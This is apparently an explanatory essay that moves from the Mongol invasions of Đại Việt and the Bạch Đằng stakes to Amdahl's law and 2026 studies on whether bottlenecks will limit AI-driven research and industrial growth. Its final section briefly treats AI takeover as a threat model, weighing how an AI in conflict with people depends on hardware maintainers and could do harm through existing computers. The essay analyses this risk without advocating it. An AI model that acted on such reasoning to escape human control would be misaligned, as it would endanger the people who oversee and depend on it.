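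The battle took place on 9 April 1288. In the traditional account, small Vietnamese boats met the fleet while the water was high, fought briefly and pretended to flee, a trick the Mongols often used. The Yuan ships chased them. When the tide turned, the current ran towards the sea and the water over the stakes grew shallow. The heavier ships ran onto the points or got stuck among them, while the light Vietnamese boats could still move about and attack. The Vietnamese destroyed or captured most of the fleet and took Omar prisoner. Togan reached China, but his army had to fight through ambushes on the road.

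The battle made the defeat far more costly, but the Yuan had already given up the invasion about a month before it.

### Are the stakes from 1288?

The estuary has silted up since the battle, and archaeologists now find stakes in fields and ponds. They have uncovered hundreds in rows at the best-known sites, Yên Giang, Đồng Vạn Muối and Đồng Má Ngựa, in Quảng Ninh province. Radiocarbon dates from Yên Giang and Đồng Má Ngựa fall between 1270 and 1400, which rules out the more famous ambush of 938, when the Vietnamese used stakes against a Chinese fleet on the same river. The dates fit the 1288 battle well but are not precise enough to separate it from the years around it, so the link also depends on the chronicles and the location.

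VietNamNet's *Hai Phong discovers 13 more stakes linked to naval battles* reports that a farmer found two large stakes in Thủy Nguyên, a district of Hải Phòng, in October 2019. Archaeologists then began to dig at the site, Cao Quỳ. Việt Nam News' *Ancient war trap shows great campaign by Trần army in 13th century* gives a radiocarbon date of 1270 to 1430 for the first nine stakes. Bùi Văn Hiếu, one of the researchers, suggested in VietnamPlus' *Ancient war trap shows great campaign by Tran army* that the stakes had kept Yuan ships out of a side river and forced them on to the main trap. The historian Lê Văn Lan proposed that the battle had three phases and that Cao Quỳ was part of the second. In February 2020 experts linked 13 more stakes, from a nearby pond, to the same battle.

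There was already one reason for doubt, because VCCI (2019), the website of Vietnam's chamber of commerce, had noted that the Cao Quỳ timbers were much larger than the stakes in Quảng Ninh and had a different shape.

Radiocarbon results published in 2026 contradict the link to 1288. Researchers dated five timbers from Cao Quỳ and three from Đầm Thượng, about five kilometres away, and all eight dated to between roughly 566 and 352 BC. The samples came from the outermost growth rings, so the dates should be close to when the trees were felled. The timbers have flat bases, and some have recesses for joints. The researchers conclude that the timbers supported stilt houses and that weathering gave some of them their pointed tops.

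Nobody has explained the earlier medieval date. It may have come from other timbers or from contaminated samples, but eight consistent results are much stronger evidence. Accounts of the battle should therefore leave out Cao Quỳ, and the three-phase theory loses its main physical evidence. The results do not affect the evidence from the Quảng Ninh stakes.

### Counting the invaders and their losses

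Estimates of Togan's army in 1285 range from about 80,000 to half a million. An army of half a million would have needed 500 tonnes of rice a day, and Togan could not feed even a much smaller force in Đại Việt. Before the war, Trần envoys in China reported preparations for an army of up to 50,000.

One list of Yuan contingents for the 1287–88 campaign adds up to 118,000 men, including the fleet's crews, while some historians give a total of 170,000. Vu puts Omar's entire force at about 18,000 when it sailed. Popular accounts of the Bạch Đằng battle claim 80,000 Yuan dead or captured, which is more than four times too high unless a large part of the land army had boarded the ships.

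Yuan writers tended to play down defeats. According to the official history, Togan left Thăng Long in 1285 because his men and horses could not use their usual skills there. Lê Tắc, a Vietnamese official who had defected to the Yuan, wrote that the Vietnamese attacked and retook the city because its defence was lax. He had no reason to flatter the Trần, so his account suggests that Togan did not simply choose to retreat because of the weather.

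Vu writes that only a fraction of Togan's troops returned in 1285. A decree from that October seems to support this, since it covers only 500 Mongols and 2,000 northern Chinese who had come back. But it leaves out the southern Chinese, who were an important part of the army, so nobody can work out the total losses from it.

### Climate or strategy?

Climate alone did not decide where Mongol rule stopped. The Yuan ruled Guangxi and Guangdong, just across the border, which are also hot and humid. Qubilai lost many men to disease on the way to Dali in 1253 but still conquered it.

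The Mongols eventually captured the king of Dali and returned him to office under their supervision, and the Song court surrendered at Hangzhou. But the rulers of Đại Việt escaped capture in all three invasions, so their princes and villages still had rulers to fight for. Rivers and islands made the escapes possible, but the Trần also needed boats ready, troops on the estates and the willingness to abandon the capital.

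The Trần could not have relied on strategy alone. The archaeologist Mark Staniforth says in La Trobe University's *The lost fleet of Kublai Khan* that Đại Việt could not beat the Mongols in open combat. The Vietnamese did lose most of the early major battles, and they won mainly against armies that were hungry, sick or already leaving. If Togan's army had stayed healthy for a few more months after April 1285, he might have taken the country. Summer probably saved the Trần that year, but only because they had avoided capture and cut his supplies until it came.

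In 1288 the Vietnamese defenders' own actions mattered more. Trần Khánh Dư's attack on the rice ships forced the Mongol army to leave before the worst of the heat, and the ambush on the Bạch Đằng River turned an orderly withdrawal into a disaster.

### Tribute without conquest

Soon after the victory of 1288, Trần Nhân Tông sent tribute to Qubilai. Some historians therefore count the wars as a Mongol success, while modern Vietnamese historians regard them as a great victory for Đại Việt.

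Qubilai was already receiving tribute before the fighting of the 1280s, but he wanted real control. He required a vassal ruler to appear before him in person, send relatives as hostages, register the population, pay taxes, supply troops and accept a Mongol overseer. The Trần sent gifts and made excuses. They gave the overseer lavish banquets but treated him as an ambassador, and they kept quiet about the detailed census they had taken in 1228. By 1287 Qubilai had decided to replace the Trần emperor with Trần Ích Tắc, a prince who had surrendered to the Yuan.

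Qubilai got none of this. The Trần kept their throne, taxes and army, and tribute was a cheap way to discourage a fourth invasion by a neighbour that had sacked their capital repeatedly. They were also used to it, having sent tribute to the Song for decades while governing themselves. For Qubilai, tribute preserved at least the appearance of submission. Relations remained tense, but the two courts kept talking. Le Minh Khai's *Chen Fu’s Visit to Dai Viet in 1293* describes a Yuan envoy's account of one mission. Qubilai was planning another attack when he died in 1294, and his successor cancelled it.

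Food was the main physical limit on the Mongol armies in Đại Việt, and heat and disease restricted how long they could search for it. The evidence is strong for 1285 and 1288, when Yuan records describe both problems, but weak for 1258. The Mongols tried doctors, supply posts, a winter start and a rice fleet, but never found a way to keep an army in the country while its rulers were still free.

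## How bottlenecks cap a fast actor, and whether they would cap AI

The Mongols took the capital of Đại Việt quickly every time but could not stay, so faster horses would hardly have helped them. Many kinds of work have a quick stage and a slow one, and speeding up the quick stage saves little time. Computer designers have a formula for calculating the time saved, and economists use similar formulas to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up research and industry, including the development of AI itself.

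### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine would bring limited gains, because some parts of a program have to run in order. Suppose a share p of a task becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole task then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In an imaginary campaign of 100 days, an army spends half its time marching and half besieging towns. If it marched ten times as fast, it would spend 5 days marching but still 50 on sieges. The campaign would take 55 days, making the army's operational speed only 1.8 times what it was. Even if the army could move instantly, the sieges would still take 50 days, so faster marching can at most double its operational speed.

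| Share of time spent marching | Marching 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Hülegü's march to Baghdad falls somewhere between the first two rows. Smith's figures with and without halts imply that the army was moving for about 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Doubling its daily distance would have brought it to Baghdad 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and cutting the marching time to zero would have brought it there three to five times as fast. Even the smaller gain is optimistic, because a pony that walks for eight hours a day instead of four has less time to graze, so the army would have needed longer halts. Amdahl's formula leaves this out because it treats the stages as separate.

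The formula also helps identify the binding constraint. Once the imaginary army marches ten times as fast, sieges take up 50 of its 55 days. Making the army march ten times faster again would save four and a half days, while engineers who halved the length of the sieges would save 25.

### Ways around a slow stage

In Amdahl's formula the slow stage is fixed, but a capable commander can move effort to it, as Qubilai did in Song China with ships and siege engineers. A commander can also replace slow work with fast work, for instance by riding past a fortress instead of taking it.

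Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At zero, neither input can replace the other at all, and extra riders are useless without extra horses. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can stand in for the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a formula for somebody who divides their time between two kinds of work, one of which becomes g times as fast:

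overall gain = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time initially spent on the work that speeds up. When σ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the gain approaches g^β. The next table applies the formula to a task where β is one half.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if half the work becomes 10 times as fast | Gain if it becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
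| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit |

A bottleneck therefore caps output only when the elasticity is below 1. At 1 or above, the slow stage still reduces the gain, but more speed elsewhere always raises output. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which row of this table is closest to the truth, and whether that will change as AI learns to do more of the slow work.

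### What might slow AI down

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. Companies use the chips' processing power, known as compute, to train models, run them and test ideas for the next ones. Outside the data centre, AI's effects may also depend on how fast machines and people work and how long experiments take.

| Possible limit | Why it might bind | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Researchers need it to test ideas as well as to train models | Better algorithms, better data, smaller tests |
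| Chips | Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and new factories take years | Older chips, more efficient use of existing ones |
| Electricity | Data centres need a lot, and grid connections can be slow | Almost any source of power, on or off the grid |
| Factories and robots | Somebody has to build the first machines before machines can build more | Converted factories, human workers directed by AI |
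| Experiments of fixed length | A five-year drug trial takes five years | Parallel trials, earlier measures of success, simulation |

Electricity is probably the easiest of these to replace, because a data centre can use power from any source. Chips are harder to replace, since older ones need more electricity and money to do the same work. Experiments of fixed length are the strictest limit on how soon a first result can arrive. Running a hundred drug trials at once produces a hundred results but does not shorten any of the trials, just as more Mongol columns would not have made the Danube freeze sooner. A fixed delay therefore matters most where each experiment depends on the one before.

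Better algorithms can replace a lot of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He still thought compute might be the most important resource for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Similarly, ponies that ate half as much would have let every valley feed twice as many, but the Mongols would have needed pasture while they bred them.

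Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If many techniques are like this, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute and would fade if that growth stopped.

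Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In the models he uses, the answer depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. He accepts that the dependence on scale makes r look higher than it is, but expects the error to be small because companies probably compare models trained only a few months apart. That is a guess about private methods, and he asks the companies to publish the figures that would settle it.

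Better data can also replace compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and data sets dating from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the balance could be different at full scale. If it is similar, a company with a fixed supply of chips still has room to improve, but that depends on finding or making better data.

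AI companies could also shift their effort if somebody deliberately restricted one input. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two problems that Anthropic sees with such a limit. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they could use the delay to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

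### More code, but few more releases

Software offers some of the best evidence of a bottleneck in the steps that follow AI's work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out whole tasks alone. The next table shows programmers' output after they had adopted every kind of tool.

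| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and his co-authors found that commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. They attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Similarly, under Amdahl's law, speeding up about a quarter of the work seventeenfold produces only a 1.3-fold gain overall.

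But releases vary in how much they contain. If programmers now put more into each one, counting releases understates the gain, just as counting lines overstates it when AI writes long-winded code. The study also doesn't measure quality directly, and it largely leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, figures from app stores suggest that finished software has not become much more useful. The supply of new apps grew in four large marketplaces, to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether many of the extra apps were poor or people had no time to find them.

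The elasticity isn't fixed, either. Simple code completion raised releases by 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all the tools together, and the newest agents already produce whole pull requests. If AI also took over reviewing, people would no longer slow that stage, and an estimate based on human reviewers would be out of date.

### The argument from institutions

The strongest case that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years.

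Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out much of this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, people adopt AI decades after researchers have invented the methods. The history of earlier technologies supports them, since factories and hospitals rarely reorganise quickly. But the precedent is weakened because earlier machines could not help with the reorganising. AI can draft a trial plan, write the software to run it and train the staff, so the delay may well be shorter this time, although patients will take as long as before to respond to a drug.

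Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the delays as permanent. They criticise people who cite clinical trials as a bottleneck without asking whether simulation or different rules could make trials faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. This gap would leave people in charge of the slowest and least defined parts of the work, and by Amdahl's law the delay would build up there.

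The argument that bottlenecks would cap AI is weaker inside an AI company, which needs few outside approvals to use its own models. If bottlenecks ease anywhere, they should ease there first.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research they were getting done. If coding had taken half their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so the bottleneck cannot be strict, provided the code was worth writing. With an elasticity of 1, researchers would be getting √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 for any elasticity from 0.3 to 3, because the amount of code already reflects how people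 chose to divide their time.

If AI writes longer code for the same result, though, the eightfold rise could really be 4.4-fold, and the gain about twofold. People also write programs with AI that they would never have bothered to write by hand. And research needs compute as well as labour. Kwa borrows a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

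If compute stays the same, 2.8 times as much labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa presents all this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

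METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. This would be the most important finding on whether bottlenecks would cap AI if outsiders could check it. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

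Bottlenecks could remain even if AI progress doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double it. Part of the growth in capabilities comes from training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding those improvements takes labour and experiments, which she assumes matter equally, so labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, she settles on about ten times. On her figures, researchers working ten times as fast would double the pace of progress, which is close to the result for the imaginary army that marched ten times as fast. Unlike the army's case, her model has no ceiling, so researchers working a hundred times as fast would speed up progress further.

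Kwa expected about 3.5 times as much labour to double the speed of research, whereas Cotra's estimate was for doubling the growth of capabilities as a whole and also allowed for ideas getting harder to find. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports are poor evidence. In an earlier METR study, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much.

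More compute for experiments could explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI had made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute, because ideas need to be tested to be useful. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiment compute is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic got around a bottleneck largely by buying more compute, which works only while more is available.

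OpenAI's figures also suggest faster progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, across 13 OpenAI models, the logarithmic measure of pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The rate of decline rose sevenfold, but OpenAI measured the loss on a single collection of its own code, and a plot of loss against time cannot separate better algorithms from more compute. Overall, there is good evidence that progress at the leading companies sped up in 2026, but much weaker evidence on whether it could keep accelerating without more chips.

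### Could robots build the factories?

The strongest argument that the physical limits won't cap AI either is that machines could make more machines. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will multiply once AI can do the thinking people do now. He calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At a growth rate of 2 or 3 per cent, doubling takes about 25 to 35 years.

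The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, power and machinery, and the machinery maker needs steel. The calculation assumes that labour costs nothing and estimates how quickly all these industries together could double their capacity. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, Binder said that growth would be about this fast even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He does not think scarce raw materials are a hard limit, and he expects any country that holds back to lose out to its competitors.

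Binder's conclusion depends on machines doing all the work. The software study is a reason to take that condition seriously, because if even one essential job still required people, they would again be the slow stage. The first generation of robots also has to come from today's factories, which human workers largely run. Yearly doubling is far beyond anything in economic history, but it is still slow by the standards of software, since output would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. Binder accepts that thermodynamics limits how fast physical things can grow.

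An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections to such growth, including production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It called explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but cautioned against high confidence, partly because physical bottlenecks remained an open question. There is no automated economy to test the argument on, so the evidence for Binder's growth rate is far weaker than the evidence that AI has sped up coding.

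### How far does the comparison with the Mongols hold?

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also used conquest as an analogy for AI. He cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean, to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes take over a large region quickly. Hernán Cortés, who led the conquest of Mexico, relied heavily on local allies, as the Mongols relied on Chinese defectors against the Song. Kokotajlo chose quick successes, while the Mongol campaigns covered here mostly failed or took decades, so each set of examples favours its own conclusion and neither can show how often fast actors run into limits.

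The closest parallel is between pasture and compute. Copying an AI model takes far less time than raising a pony, but every running copy needs chips and power, as every pony needs grass. The number of copies a data centre can run is its total compute divided by what each copy uses, just as Sinor divided the pasture of the Hungarian plain by the acreage each horse needed. His result depended heavily on the acreage per horse, and the equivalent figure for AI is even less stable because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same work. Any estimate of how many AI workers the world's chips could support will therefore go out of date quickly.

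A shortage of chips would also do less damage than a shortage of grass. An army that has eaten its pasture has to move or lose its horses, but an AI system that gets no new chips can keep working at its present scale. Most limits on AI would therefore only delay or halt its growth. A conflict in which AI lost the people who maintain its hardware would be an exception. Grass grows without help, but power stations and chip factories need staff, and without them an AI system could end up like Hülegü in Syria, able to win but not to stay. This dependence gives people some protection, which would weaken as robots took over the maintenance.

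A cap on growth also doesn't prevent harm done before growth reaches the cap. Within a year, the Mongols destroyed Hungary's royal army, laid waste much of the plain and killed many people. Whatever made them leave came too late to prevent this. AI could do serious damage through existing computers, before any new factories are built. Binder notes that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release because Anthropic's models had become so good at hacking.

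People can also use a bottleneck deliberately, as the Trần did when they kept rice from the Yuan armies. Tadepalli thinks his results favour rules that restrict compute for research. Such rules would work best on an input that companies cannot easily replace, and the two OpenAI models with the same pretraining loss show the risk of choosing the wrong one. The Trần had an easier choice because nothing could replace food, but even they had to cut off the supply more than once.
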